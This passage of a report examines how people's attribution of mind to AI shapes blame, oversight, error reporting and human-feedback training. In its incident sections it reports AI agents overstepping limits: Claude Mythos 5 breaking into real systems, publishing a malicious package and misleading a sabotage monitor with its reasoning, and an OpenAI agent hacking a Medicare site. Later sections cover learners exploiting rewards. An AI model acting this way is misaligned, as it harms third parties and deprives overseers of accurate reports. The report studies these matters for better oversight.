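Participants first divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI. Of the 190 who passed the comprehension checks on both stories, 69 (36%) gave the AI some fault in at least one. The AI received some fault in about 40% of answers on the manuscript and 37% on the data loss, but only 16% on the kidnapping and 10% on the diet. In the last two stories, nothing showed that the company's product had caused the harm.

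Some participants treated the AI as largely independent of the company. One gave it 65% of the fault for the data loss because it had deleted the records "without checking with anyone first", and saw no reason to blame the company separately. Another gave the AI 35% but pointed out that it could delete files only if the deployer's settings allowed it.

Seeing more mind in AI had little to do with these answers, since the correlations between how much mind participants saw and how much they faulted the AI were weak enough to be due to chance. However, participants rated mind in the AI systems they used in daily life, not the ones in the stories, and two-thirds of them gave the lowest possible answer to both questions about experience. The result is weak evidence about how people would judge an AI that seemed to have a mind in the story.

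The experiment also tested the Path Model of Blame. Participants said whether each party had caused the harm, had intended it, ought to have prevented it and could have done so. Nguyen and colleagues then compared pairs of parties who had both caused harm by accident. The party with more obligation and capacity to prevent the harm got at least as much fault in 84% of pairs, compared with about 58% when the researchers shuffled the shares of fault at random. But when participants gave identical answers about two parties on all these points, the parties' shares were within ten points of each other in only 37% of pairs. The model is therefore good at predicting which party gets more of the fault, but not how much each gets.

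### Where the AI's share goes

Next, the researchers told participants that the AI could not be legally at fault and asked them to divide the fault among the other three parties. Three participants who had first given the same answer about the leaked manuscript now gave different ones. The table shows their answers in percent and two standards for judging them.

| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI |
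|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer of all three participants | 10 | 40 | 35 | 15 |
| Standard 1: the deployer takes the AI's share | 10 | 55 | 35 | – |
| Standard 2: the other shares grow in proportion | 11.8 | 47.1 | 41.2 | – |
| Participant A's second answer | 10 | 55 | 35 | – |
| Participant B's second answer | 12 | 47 | 41 | – |
| Participant C's second answer | 25 | 30 | 45 | – |

Nguyen and colleagues call the two standards the absolute and the proportional reference. Under the absolute reference, the deployer's share should rise by the AI's full 15 points, to 55%. Under the proportional reference, the remaining shares should keep their relative sizes. Those shares add up to 85%, so dividing each by 0.85 brings the total back to 100%.

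Participant A gave the whole share to the deployer, so there was no leak against the absolute reference. Participant B gave 2 points to the victim and 6 to the user, which is a leak of 8 points against the absolute reference but none against the proportional one. Participant C cut the deployer's share and raised the victim's and the user's, which is a leak of 25 points against the absolute reference and about 17 against the proportional one.

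Such changes cost money in a court that deducts the victim's own share of fault from the damages. For a loss of $100,000, participant A's victim could recover up to $90,000, participant B's up to $88,000 and participant C's up to $75,000.

By the absolute reference, blame leaked in 71 (73%) of the 97 answers that had given the AI some fault. It leaked to the user alone in 31, to the victim alone in 23 and to both in 17. By the proportional reference, it leaked in only 26 of 95 (27%), a count that excludes the two answers that had given the AI all the fault.

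The gap between 73% and 27% comes from a choice about who ought to answer for an AI's mistakes, which can't be settled from the data. American law has precedents for both standards. In the Pennsylvania case *Spencer v. Johnson*, the jury put 19% of the fault on an employee and 45% on the employer, and the court added the two together. Someone who thinks of an AI as the deployer's employee would do the same, and would count anything less than the combined share as a leak. In *Paradise Valley Hospital v. Schlossman*, one party was insolvent, and the court divided the shortfall between two others in proportion to their fault, raising their shares from 10% and 40% to 20% and 80%. Someone who sees the AI as a similarly absent party would find participant B's answer fair. Nguyen and colleagues give the arguments for the absolute reference but don't commit to it.

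The higher figure is also weaker evidence about people's attitudes than it seems. Scaling up the remaining shares is enough to produce a leak by the absolute reference, unless the victim and the user had little or no fault to begin with. So Participant B may have had no wish to protect the company. The lower figure is harder to explain away, although it includes some small changes. When the AI's original share was 10% or less, a shift of just over one point could count.

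A real jury would never see the AI on the verdict form, but no group in this experiment divided the fault among three parties, without the AI, from the start. Such a group would show whether being able to blame the AI first changes the verdict jurors reach. If the verdicts were the same, the option of blaming the AI would have made no difference to what the victim received.

### When jurors can see who pays

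The last part of the experiment was about how shares of fault determine what each party pays. Suppose a jury puts 10% of the fault for a $100,000 loss on the victim, 20% on the deployer and 70% on the user, who has no money. Under proportionate liability, each defendant pays only its own share, so the victim gets $20,000. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect everything both defendants owe from either one, so the deployer pays $90,000. Under a third rule, contributory negligence, victims get nothing if they have even 1% of the fault.

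Nguyen and colleagues taught some participants joint and several liability, contributory negligence or a milder version of one of them. The others learned only rules without sudden jumps in what a defendant owes. Everyone then divided the fault again while a calculator showed what each defendant might owe. The researchers expected participants to adjust their answers to help the victim, but few did. Only 10 of 258 answers (3.9%) crossed the threshold at which one of the rules with sudden jumps takes effect, compared with 3 of 131 (2.3%) in the comparison group.

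Those who did cross the threshold seldom mentioned the money. One participant raised the deployer's share for the leaked manuscript from 10% to 51%, exactly the point at which the deployer could have to pay the user's share as well. The participant explained the increase by assuming that the company had given the user reason to think the manuscript was safe, a detail that was not in the story.

Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for cases in which careless deployers and users of generative AI cause harm together. This would help a victim whose case against the deployer had weakened because blame shifted to a user with no money. It wouldn't help victims who are blamed themselves, or those whose jury finds the deployer free of fault, as the participant who gave the AI 65% might have done.

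The researchers also argue that jurors would be unlikely to abuse the rule by inventing fault for an innocent company. Their evidence fits this but doesn't settle it. Joint and several liability raised the chance of a finding that favoured the victim by an estimated 0.6 percentage points, but the true effect could be as large as 7.5 points. The participants also decided after reading a paragraph, without lawyers, witnesses or other jurors.

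### Feeling less in control beside a machine

Dividing blame fairly matters less if an overseer catches the error before it causes an accident. Psychologists have studied whether working beside a machine makes people feel that the outcome is less up to them, much as bystanders in a crowd feel less obliged to help.

Le, Burke and Bayliss (2026), in *Working with an Online Artificial Partner Enhances Implicit and Reduces Explicit Sense of Agency*, used a simple computer game, which Dolan (2026) describes in *The bystander effect applies to virtual agents, new psychology research shows*. A shape grew on the screen, and the 123 participants had to press a key before it turned red or lose many points. Sometimes they played alone, and sometimes with Bobby, a smiling virtual partner that could also stop the shape if it grew dangerously large. After each round, they rated how much control they had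 felt from 0 to 100. They also held down the spacebar to show how long they thought the gap between a tone and a colour change had lasted.

Participants felt less in control when Bobby could act, but they judged the gap between their action and its outcome to be shorter. Psychologists treat a shorter perceived gap as a sign that people unconsciously link the outcome more closely to their own action. Le and colleagues suggest that this helps people tell their own actions from a partner's. Dolan calls it "unconscious brain activity", but the measure was a time estimate, and the article doesn't mention any brain recording.

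In a second experiment with 102 people, Bobby sometimes only watched. Participants then felt as much in control as when they were alone, so the face made no difference unless Bobby could also intervene.

This seems to come more from the partner's power to act than from its perceived mind. *The sense of agency when working with human and robotic partners*, a thesis from the same university, reports that people felt less control with a partner whether they believed it was a human, a robotic avatar or a preprogrammed computer. But *Attribution of intentional agency towards robots reduces one's own sense of agency* (Ciardo, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) links the reduced feeling of control to seeing the robot as an intentional agent, so the role of perceived mind is still open.

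A lower rating isn't necessarily a failure of responsibility, because participants did have less control over the outcome when Bobby could also stop the shape. Le and colleagues also asked about control, not duty or blame, and a person can feel only partly in control of a system but still feel fully obliged to watch it.

### Taking a model's advice

Overseers also must decide when to trust a system over their own judgement. Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, had 410 Americans answer 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, participants saw what they believed was ChatGPT's choice and could change their own. The advice really came from people who had answered the questions earlier, and it was right about as often as the participants were.

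Participants also rated how capable ChatGPT was of 20 mental states, on scales from 1 to 100. Their average ratings were 12 for experience and 59 for intelligence, which covered abilities such as planning, reasoning and memory. When ChatGPT disagreed with them, participants who saw more intelligence in it took its advice more often, while those who saw more experience in it took the advice slightly less often. Colombatto and colleagues suggest that people may expect an emotional AI to be more volatile or biased.

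Participants who thought ChatGPT more likely to be conscious were no more willing to take its advice. The results were about 50 times as likely if there was no correlation as if there was a positive one. Yet these participants said they trusted ChatGPT more in general. A company that surveyed its overseers about trust could therefore misjudge how readily they take an AI's advice.

Participants switched their answer in 58% of the cases where ChatGPT disagreed with them, but their accuracy barely rose, from 62.7% to 63.1%. Those who received better advice were no more likely to accept it. Overseers may likewise defer to a system that seems intelligent more than its accuracy justifies. But the study is correlational, so it can't show that making a model seem more intelligent would make people defer to it more. It also used trivia questions with nothing at stake, and people may be more careful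 about a loan or a diagnosis.

### Does feeling responsible lead to better checking?

We can't tell from these experiments, because none of them measured whether people check an AI's work. Le and colleagues' participants had no work to inspect, and Colombatto and colleagues' participants had to rely on what they already knew. The game with Bobby doesn't show that overseers neglect their work, and we can't assume that making them feel more responsible would improve it.

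People who feel responsible may well look harder for errors, but that helps only if they have the time, information and skill to find them. The pilots of Flight 447 knew their own lives were at stake, and one said shortly before the crash that they had "tried everything", but they still couldn't understand what the plane was doing.

Fear of blame could also make an overseer too cautious. Suppose that 10 of an AI's 100 loan decisions are wrong. One reviewer flags 12 decisions, including 8 of the wrong ones. Another, worried about being blamed, flags 60, including 9 of the wrong ones. The second reviewer misses one error instead of two, but holds up 51 good decisions instead of 4. Any test of whether responsibility improves oversight would have to measure both missed errors and good decisions flagged by mistake.

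Ye proposes making responsibility depend on understanding. Institutions would identify the decisions for which somebody must be able to explain the reasoning, endorse the outcome, respond to challenges and correct mistakes. In scientific peer review, for example, a reviewer could use a model's criticism after assessing it independently, but would have to be able to defend it. This is more demanding than asking someone to click "approve". But it could still create a moral crumple zone if an employer required people to vouch for decisions without the time to understand them or the authority to refuse.

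### Where the rules place responsibility

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires human oversight of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or lending. Developers must design them so that people can understand their limits, override their outputs and stop them. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act also mentions people's tendency to rely too much on a system's output. In principle, this addresses much of what Elish criticised, because it requires the person in charge to have real control.

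These duties were originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring and lending. The duties may therefore not yet bind a particular company, even if the original date has passed.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive governs compensation for harm from defective products released from 9 December 2026. As Nguyen and colleagues explain, it treats software, including AI systems, as a product. People harmed by a defective product don't have to prove that anyone was negligent, but they must show that the defect caused the damage. If two or more companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can hold them jointly and severally liable. These rules leave less room for arguments about whether a company was careless or its AI acted on its own. No US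 state has adopted strict liability for AI products, according to Nguyen and colleagues.

Colorado passed a narrower rule in 2026, in the law that replaced its earlier AI Act. It covers lawsuits under the state's antidiscrimination law over important decisions that an automated system materially influenced. The rule divides responsibility between developers and deployers according to how much each was at fault. A bank and the company that built its lending model might each be held responsible for part of a discriminatory refusal. The law doesn't specify how large each share should be, so a court could still be swayed by how independent the model seemed.

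## Does it affect whether and how AI errors are reported?

Developers and deployers can fix an error only if they find out about it, and what they fix depends on what they think went wrong. Seeing a mind in an AI could affect both, but the evidence is indirect. Researchers have mostly measured how angry people are about an AI's error or how much they blame the AI, not whether they report the error.

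### From an error to a fix

Suppose a hospital's AI suggests ten times the right drug dose for a child. A nurse or pharmacist has to notice the error before they can report it. They may check less closely if the AI seems intelligent, since people in Colombatto and colleagues' experiment took ChatGPT's advice more often when they saw more intelligence in it.

The nurse then has to decide that the error is worth reporting. Anger makes a report more likely, and fear of being blamed for nearly giving the dose makes it less likely. The report also has to name a cause, which might be the model, the software that sends it the patient's weight, or a rushed check. Finally, someone at the hospital or the developer has to act, and they will probably start with the cause named in the report.

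### Less outrage at a biased algorithm

*Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, by Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, describes eight studies relevant to whether people report AI errors. In most of them, participants read about a technology company that hires almost no women because its applicant screener, either an algorithm or a human resources specialist, gives women lower ratings. The table shows participants' average ratings, on a scale from 0 to 100, in three of the studies.

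| Rating | Algorithm | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Screener's prejudiced motive (second study) | 59.4 | 74.7 |
| Outrage at the discrimination (second study) | 61.1 | 73.4 |
| Outrage at the company before the discrimination is revealed (third study) | 23.6 | 11.4 |
| Outrage at the company afterwards (third study) | 64.5 | 60.2 |
| Company's liability for intentional discrimination (eighth study) | 49.1 | 66.6 |

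Participants were less outraged when an algorithm discriminated than when a person did, and in a mediation test, their ratings of whether dislike of women was the motive accounted for the whole difference. Dislike is a state of mind, so this result links perceived mind to outrage, though dislike of women is a narrower aspect of mind than agency or experience.

The first 240 people in the second study showed no reliable difference in outrage, so the researchers recruited more than 500 others. Adding participants after a disappointing result raises the risk of a false positive. But five further studies, including one with 1,503 people in the United Kingdom, found the same difference.

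Participants in the third study ended up about as outraged at the company when an algorithm discriminated as when a human did. Learning of the discrimination raised their outrage less when an algorithm was responsible, but they had already disliked the company's use of one. The result on liability is also less striking than it looks, because participants were judging a claim of intentional discrimination. People who doubt that an algorithm can intend anything would find that claim weaker, but might still support one that didn't depend on intent.

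If people are less outraged because they see no motive, making the algorithm seem more human should increase their outrage. In the seventh study, 737 people read about an algorithm that was either "just like a human being", with tastes and opinions of its own, or a tool that performs calculations. The humanlike description raised the rating for prejudiced motive from 46 to 60 but left outrage at 52. Bigman and colleagues suggest that a humanlike algorithm also invites trust and forgiveness, which cancelled out the effect of seeing more motive. They measured neither trust nor forgiveness, so this is a guess.

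The study that comes closest to measuring reporting had 155 participants from Norwegian technology firms. They were slightly less outraged by a biased algorithm than by a biased colleague (6.2 compared with 6.6 out of 7), and the gap was larger among those who said they knew more about AI. But their views did not reliably differ on whether the company should apologise publicly, run an internal audit and try to hire more women. The study therefore gives no sign that people who are less outraged want less done, although its sample was small enough to miss a modest difference.

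Bigman and colleagues warn that discrimination by algorithms could more easily go "unnoticed and unopposed". That is plausible for complaints driven by anger, such as those from customers or campaigners, but less so for reports made as part of a job, such as the form a pharmacist files about every wrong dose.

In a simple, direct test, pharmacists could review a set of prescriptions that includes a tenfold overdose, suggested by software in one group and by a colleague in the other. Researchers would count how many pharmacists filled in a five-minute incident form and record what cause they gave. Researchers could also run similar tests to count how many customers complain about a wrong bill or how many employees report a flawed analysis.

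### Fear of blame

Safety researchers have long worried that people hide errors when they expect punishment. In a 1996 study of hospital nursing teams, the management researcher Amy Edmondson found that better-led teams had more recorded drug errors, apparently because their nurses were less afraid to report them. A low number of reports can therefore mean that people are afraid to report errors. To reduce this fear in aviation, NASA runs a programme that lets pilots in the United States report their own mistakes and removes their names from the reports. The regulator usually waives the penalty for an unintentional violation reported within ten days.

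*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) lists seven features that designers of a reporting system have to decide on, including whether reporters are anonymous, who submits reports, whether anyone enforces reporting, and what happens after a report is made.

An AI's involvement could make people either more or less willing to report errors. An employee who reports a chatbot's mistake may reveal that they used the chatbot and missed the mistake, and people who use AI at work already risk seeming lazy or less competent. But reporting a program doesn't get a colleague into trouble, and it may feel safer still if the employee thinks others will blame the AI. Nobody seems to have measured which effect is stronger.

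Companies also have reputations to protect. In September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had targeted an online wiki, but only after Reuters reported it. According to Fortune (2026), unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured staff, which doesn't fully answer the claim about executives. It also argued that the industry has no standard for disclosing such behaviour. On 16 September it published a voluntary framework, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, and six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour.

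### A change of diagnosis at Anthropic

The cause named in a report can determine what gets fixed, as four incidents at Anthropic illustrate. In each, a Claude model was taking a cybersecurity test in which it had to break into a machine and retrieve hidden information. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and the models broke into real systems.

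In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library where programmers get most Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it. One of them leaked credentials, which the model used to get into a security company's database.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, called the first three incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of alignment. The harness is the software that runs a model in a test, and alignment is how well a model's conduct matches what people intend. Most of the remedies followed from that diagnosis. Anthropic planned to secure its test environments, monitor tests more closely and check its vendors more rigorously, though it also promised more training on the kind of conduct seen in the PyPI case.

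In September, Anthropic published a fuller assessment. The misconfiguration was still the immediate cause, and the company believes the incidents wouldn't have happened without it. But it now judged the models' conduct misaligned as well, because they had explained away evidence that the internet was real and pursued the task recklessly.

The evidence came partly from rerunning Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript with some details changed. When Anthropic made it clearer that the systems were real, the model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Copies of the model that saw the same outputs without the preceding work were much more likely to recognise a real system.

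Because of the new diagnosis, Anthropic added tests in which the task has no permitted solution and expanded the training that rewards a model for accepting failure in such cases. It had left some early training of this kind out of Mythos 5, partly because the training seemed to make the model lazier, and now considers that a mistake. If the investigation had ended in July, engineers could have closed the internet connection without learning that the training needed to change.

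Closing the connection wouldn't have been enough in every case. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions after testers had deliberately given it internet access.

Mind attribution played a part in Anthropic's first diagnosis, which held that Claude believed its targets were simulated. That made the attacks look like an honest mistake. Anthropic later wrote that it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed". The model's explanations also misled an automated monitor that looks for sabotage and reckless acts. The monitor flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, and about 50% when it couldn't. People who investigate an AI's error may be misled in the same way, particularly if the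 AI writes a fluent account of its reasoning.

Engineers can call a model's behaviour misaligned and correct it without deciding whether the model can deserve blame. Anthropic was assessing its own product, so an outside check matters, and the company has given the evaluation organisation METR access to transcripts and staff for an independent investigation.

### What a report needs to separate

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts the causes of incidents into three groups. System factors include training and a developer's standing instructions to the model. Contextual factors include the task, the tools and the information available. Cognitive errors are the agent's own failures to observe, understand, decide or act properly. These errors come last in the chain and are the easiest to see, but they arise from system and contextual factors. A report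 that ends with "the agent made a bad decision" therefore leaves out most of what someone could change.

In a practical report, it helps to separate the model's behaviour, its instructions, its tools and permissions, and its supervision. The table does this for the PyPI incident.

| Part | What went wrong | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | The model explained away signs that the internet was real and published the package | Change the training and the tests before release |
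| Instructions | The prompt wrongly ruled out internet access and set no limits on where to search | State which systems the model may attack |
| Tools and permissions | The test machine could reach the internet | Isolate the machine and check the connection |
| Supervision | Nobody stopped the run, and staff found it in a later review | Monitor tests live and halt them when a model goes online |

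The people who could correct each part may work for different organisations. In this case, an outside partner built the test environment and Anthropic trained the model. A report that blames only "the AI" gives none of them a clear task, and it may encourage the blame leakage that Nguyen and colleagues found among mock jurors.

Outsiders seldom have the records needed to fill in such a table. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers and deployers keep logs of an agent's activity, documents about the system and details of its tools, and make them available to investigators. Public incident databases rely on voluntary reports and usually lack sensitive material such as a model's written reasoning. That reasoning is useful evidence of how an error happened, but investigators should compare it with what the model did.

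### The Medicare breach

Information can also arrive late. On 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. The agent failed to get non-public data from another government body, then hacked the Medicare site and retrieved both public and non-public data. The government said the agent had accessed no personal information.

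Documents tabled in the Australian parliament show where the time went.

| Date in Australia | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the site |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident after reviewing billions of agent runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
| 11 September | The agency's staff see the email during a daily check |
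| 15 September | They confirm that the site has a vulnerability |

OpenAI took up to 54 days to find and record the breach, and at least another 29 to tell the agency. It emailed its notice to an address for security tips from the public. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator heard about it nine days later. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" and had given notice in an unacceptable way, according to Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026).

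Nobody noticed the breach at first, and the later delays came from a slow disclosure and a poorly chosen inbox. Nothing in these documents suggests that anyone delayed because of how much mind they saw in the agent, so the case is not evidence about mind attribution.

The incident shows that the same event can be described in two ways. OpenAI's email was about a "security vulnerability" that a model had identified and used, and the agency's staff began checking and repairing the site. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles later compared the agent to someone who had scaled a low fence without being asked to. The first description leads to better security for the site, while the second leads to questions about the agent and the company that ran it. Both were accurate, but the government needed the second early too. Fortune reports that officials weren't confident they knew what the agent had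 been doing until a technical briefing with OpenAI twelve days after the email.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline.

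An incident report under SB 53 must give the date, explain why the incident qualifies, describe it in a short, plain statement, and say whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. The RAISE Act also requires the date, the reasons and a short description. Neither law requires the developer to separate the model's behaviour from its instructions, permissions and supervision, so a developer could write that a model had "acted unexpectedly" without mentioning that nobody was supervising it.

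Many incidents would never reach that stage. SB 53 counts a loss of control over a model only if it causes death or bodily injury, so the Medicare breach probably wouldn't qualify.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has a similar gap. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, the code allows five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. It has no category for misaligned behaviour that causes neither. The code does place more emphasis on causes. Ezell and colleagues note that its third draft called for an account of the chain of events and an analysis of root causes, although the EU had not yet explained how to do that analysis.

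It is hard to diagnose an incident carefully under a short deadline. Anthropic identified its first three incidents on 24 July, published one explanation six days later and revised it in September. A developer with 72 hours can usually say what happened and who may be affected, but may well be wrong about the cause. Regulators could ask for the basic facts first and, once the developer has examined the logs, require a second report that separates the causes.

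## Does it distort the human feedback used to train and test models?

Developers train and test AI models partly on human feedback, such as ratings, comparisons and corrections of their output. Seeing a mind in a model could distort this feedback, but nobody seems to have shown that it does. Researchers have shown that other things sway raters, such as how confident an answer sounds. Training can pass errors in feedback on to the model, where they can affect everyone who uses it.

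### How a bias gets into training

*Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lodoen and Orchard, 2025) describes the usual method in three steps. First, people judge a model's answers, often by choosing the better of two. Developers then use these judgments to train a reward model, a second program that predicts how people would judge an answer. Finally, they train the original model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

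A standard equation connects people's choices to the quality of the answers. It gives the probability that someone prefers answer A to answer B:

P(A preferred) = σ(qA − qB)

Here q is the quality of an answer, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) turns any difference in quality into a probability between 0 and 1. If the answers are equally good, the difference is 0 and each wins half the time.

Suppose people also favour answers that seem more humanlike, whatever their quality. If m is the amount of humanlike cues in an answer, such as "I'm worried about you", and β is how strongly these cues sway people, the equation becomes:

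P(A preferred) = σ(qA − qB + β(mA − mB))

In an example with invented numbers, A is worse than B by 0.5, so it should win 38% of the time. But A has a cue advantage of 1, and β is 0.8. The total is −0.5 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.3, so A wins 57% of the time. The reward model learns only from the choices, so it scores A 0.3 higher than B instead of 0.5 lower, and training favours the worse answer.

The harm would spread beyond one pair of answers. With these numbers, one extra unit of humanlike cues raises a model's reward as much as 0.8 units of quality. Adding a caring phrase is much easier than being right more often, so the model could become more humanlike without becoming any better.

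Lodoen and Orchard report that raters agreed with one another 76% of the time at OpenAI and 63% at Anthropic. Collecting thousands of comparisons evens out random disagreement, but it would not remove a preference that most raters share.

Preferring a humanlike manner isn't always an error, though. Someone who asks for comfort after a bereavement can reasonably count warmth as part of an answer's quality. But it is an error to prefer the warmer answer to a question about a drug dose when that answer gives the wrong dose.

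### When a bias cancels out

People may also mark work down simply because an AI made it. Suppose a rater takes c points off every AI output. When the rater compares two AI answers, the penalty disappears:

(qA − c) − (qB − c) = qA − qB

The penalty does matter when people compare an AI's work with a human's. If c is 0.5, another invented number, and the two answers are equally good, people choose the AI's 38% of the time instead of 50%.

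The penalty also matters when people rate answers one at a time. Suppose an answer worth 7 out of 10 gets 6.5. If every model loses the same half point, the models are still ranked correctly, but a developer that releases only models with an average of 7 would hold back one that deserved to pass. If raters became used to AI and stopped applying the penalty, scores would rise without any improvement in the models.

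A bias distorts comparisons between AI answers only if it affects one answer more than the other. If raters mark down an answer that sounds mechanical more than one that sounds human, the humanlike answer gains an advantage, as in the first example.

### Teaching a virtual dog

Raters may also mean something by their feedback that the training method does not account for. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) tested whether people use rewards as incentives for a learner to collect or as messages about what is right. In one experiment, 39 people trained virtual dogs to follow a path to a house without entering the garden. After each step, they could give the dog anything from a mild electric shock to a few treats.

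The difference matters if a trainer gives a dog a treat for every step towards the house. A dog that takes the treats as messages learns the route, but one that tries to get as many treats as possible learns to walk back and forth along the path, earning more each time it heads towards the house, and never goes in. Of the 39 participants, 36 gave feedback that contained at least one loop like this, which a learner could repeat to gain more reward.

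In three further experiments, each with 180 people, the learners were real algorithms that appeared on screen as a dog or a four-year-old boy. Participants could teach the whole task to algorithms that treated feedback as messages. Algorithms that maximised reward learned to stay on the path, but participants were much less successful at getting them to finish the task. Participants did not cut rewards more for these learners than for the others, even though these learners were exploiting the rewards.

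A similar problem arises with language models, because they are trained to maximise ratings. A user who clicks thumbs-up to say that a recipe worked may also be rewarding the flattery in the response's first line.

Ho and colleagues point out that sending a message only makes sense if the learner can work out what the teacher wants. In that sense, participants taught as if they were addressing a mind. But the researchers did not measure how much mind participants saw in the learners, and every learner looked like a dog or a child. Participants also kept sending messages to learners that did not respond as intended, which suggests they were following a general teaching habit more than judging a particular learner's mind.

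Feedback also depends on what people expect. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017), researchers told people that their virtual dog was "bad", "alright" or "good" at a similar task. The dog behaved accordingly for two rounds. In the third, every dog took the same safe but roundabout route. On a scale from −50 to 50, people gave its first step an average of 9.8 if the dog had been bad, −18.3 if it had been alright and −10.8 if it had been good. Only the rating for the formerly bad dog clearly differed from the others.

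A user who has had an hour of useless replies might approve a mediocre answer that someone used to a better model would reject. Comparing two answers side by side reduces this problem, because the rater brings the same expectations to both. MacGlashan and colleagues instead changed the learner, with an algorithm that treats feedback as a measure of whether an action was better or worse than the learner's current behaviour. They used it to teach a small robot five behaviours.

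Seeing a mind in a model could affect these expectations, since people may demand more of a model that seems clever. The experiment doesn't test this, because the researchers varied the dog's record, not how much mind it seemed to have.

### Are people polite to computers?

People tend to be kinder about someone's work when that person asks for their opinion directly. Nass and colleagues (1999), in *Are people polite to computers?*, tested whether people treat computers the same way. In the first of two studies, each with 30 people, participants did a task with a computer and then rated its performance on the same computer, on an identical one or on paper. Their ratings were more positive and more uniform when they gave them on the same computer. The second study found the same with computers that spoke.

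The result did not replicate in a larger study. *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (Heyselaar, 2023) repeated the text version with 132 people. A computer taught them facts about American life, gave them a quiz and praised its own teaching. In the original study, ratings of the computer averaged 5.6 when people gave them on that same computer and 4.5 when they used a different one. In the replication, the average was 5.7 in both cases.

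Heyselaar suggests that people treat a technology as a social partner only while it is new. That may be right, but the original comparison had only about ten people per group, so the difference could also have been due to chance. Heyselaar also mentions that participants may have been polite to both computers because they assumed the two shared data over the internet.

*Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* predicts that people will apply social rules to chatbots, because chatbots are newer than desktop computers and behave much more socially. Nobody seems to have tested this by repeating the politeness experiment with a language model.

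*One size fits all?* reports that people were less considerate towards robots than towards humans. *No Universal Courtesy* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,684 people in which politeness faded faster in conversations with an AI than between humans, although a humanlike avatar slowed the decline. Politeness may not predict ratings, though, because someone can write politely to a chatbot and still give it a low rating.

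If people are polite to chatbots, their politeness probably distorts ratings given inside a conversation the most, because the user is grading the system they have just been talking to. But perceived mind might not be the cause of that politeness. Nass and his colleagues argued that people respond socially to computers automatically, without consciously believing that computers have human traits.

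### Knowing that an AI will learn

Raters may also change their answers because they know an AI will learn from them. In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, Treiman and colleagues (2024) used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and a second player accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything.

The researchers told some participants that their choices would train an AI to make such offers. Across five experiments, these participants changed their choices to teach the AI to be fair, even when they would not benefit from its training. They kept doing so in a later session, when their choices no longer trained the AI.

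Whether this is a distortion depends on what the feedback is for. The feedback would mislead a developer who wants to predict which offers people accept, but it would help one who wants a fair AI. Similarly, a rater may enjoy a flattering answer but reject it because they don't want the model to flatter everyone. Participants also didn't need to see a mind in the AI, since someone can want a program to make fair offers without thinking it understands fairness.

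### The same music with a different label

*Is there a "mind" behind the music?* (Wu and Holmes, 2026) reports two studies of how people respond to instrumental music that they think an AI composed. The studies had 399 participants in total, but only the second, with 300, tested the effect of labelling music as human or AI. Its participants heard eight one-minute clips, four by human composers and four by an AI program. The researchers labelled half of each set as human and half as AI.

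Participants imagined a story while listening to 57% of the clips labelled human and 50% of those labelled AI. They rated their imagined stories as slightly more engaging when the clip was labelled human (3.42 compared with 3.23 out of 6). The true composer made no reliable difference to either result.

The likely explanation involves perceived intention, which is one aspect of perceived mind. Participants heard less intention to express something in music labelled as AI, and those who heard more intention in a piece were more likely to imagine a story. Wu and Holmes treat this analysis as exploratory, and it can't show whether the perceived intention or the story came first. A listener who imagines a chase may well then decide that the composer meant something by the music.

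The study also differs from language model training. Imagining a story is different from judging quality, although participants' ratings of how enjoyable and moving the music was followed a similar pattern. In most training, raters know that both answers come from an AI, so both carry the same label and any penalty for it may cancel out. The result matters more for tests that compare AI work with human work.

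### Confident errors

There is much better evidence that an answer's tone distorts ratings. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, asked one group of people to rate the quality of texts such as news summaries and how-to guides, and another group to check the same texts for ten kinds of error. Refusing a reasonable request reduced the quality rating most. Factual errors reduced it much less, perhaps because they are harder to find.

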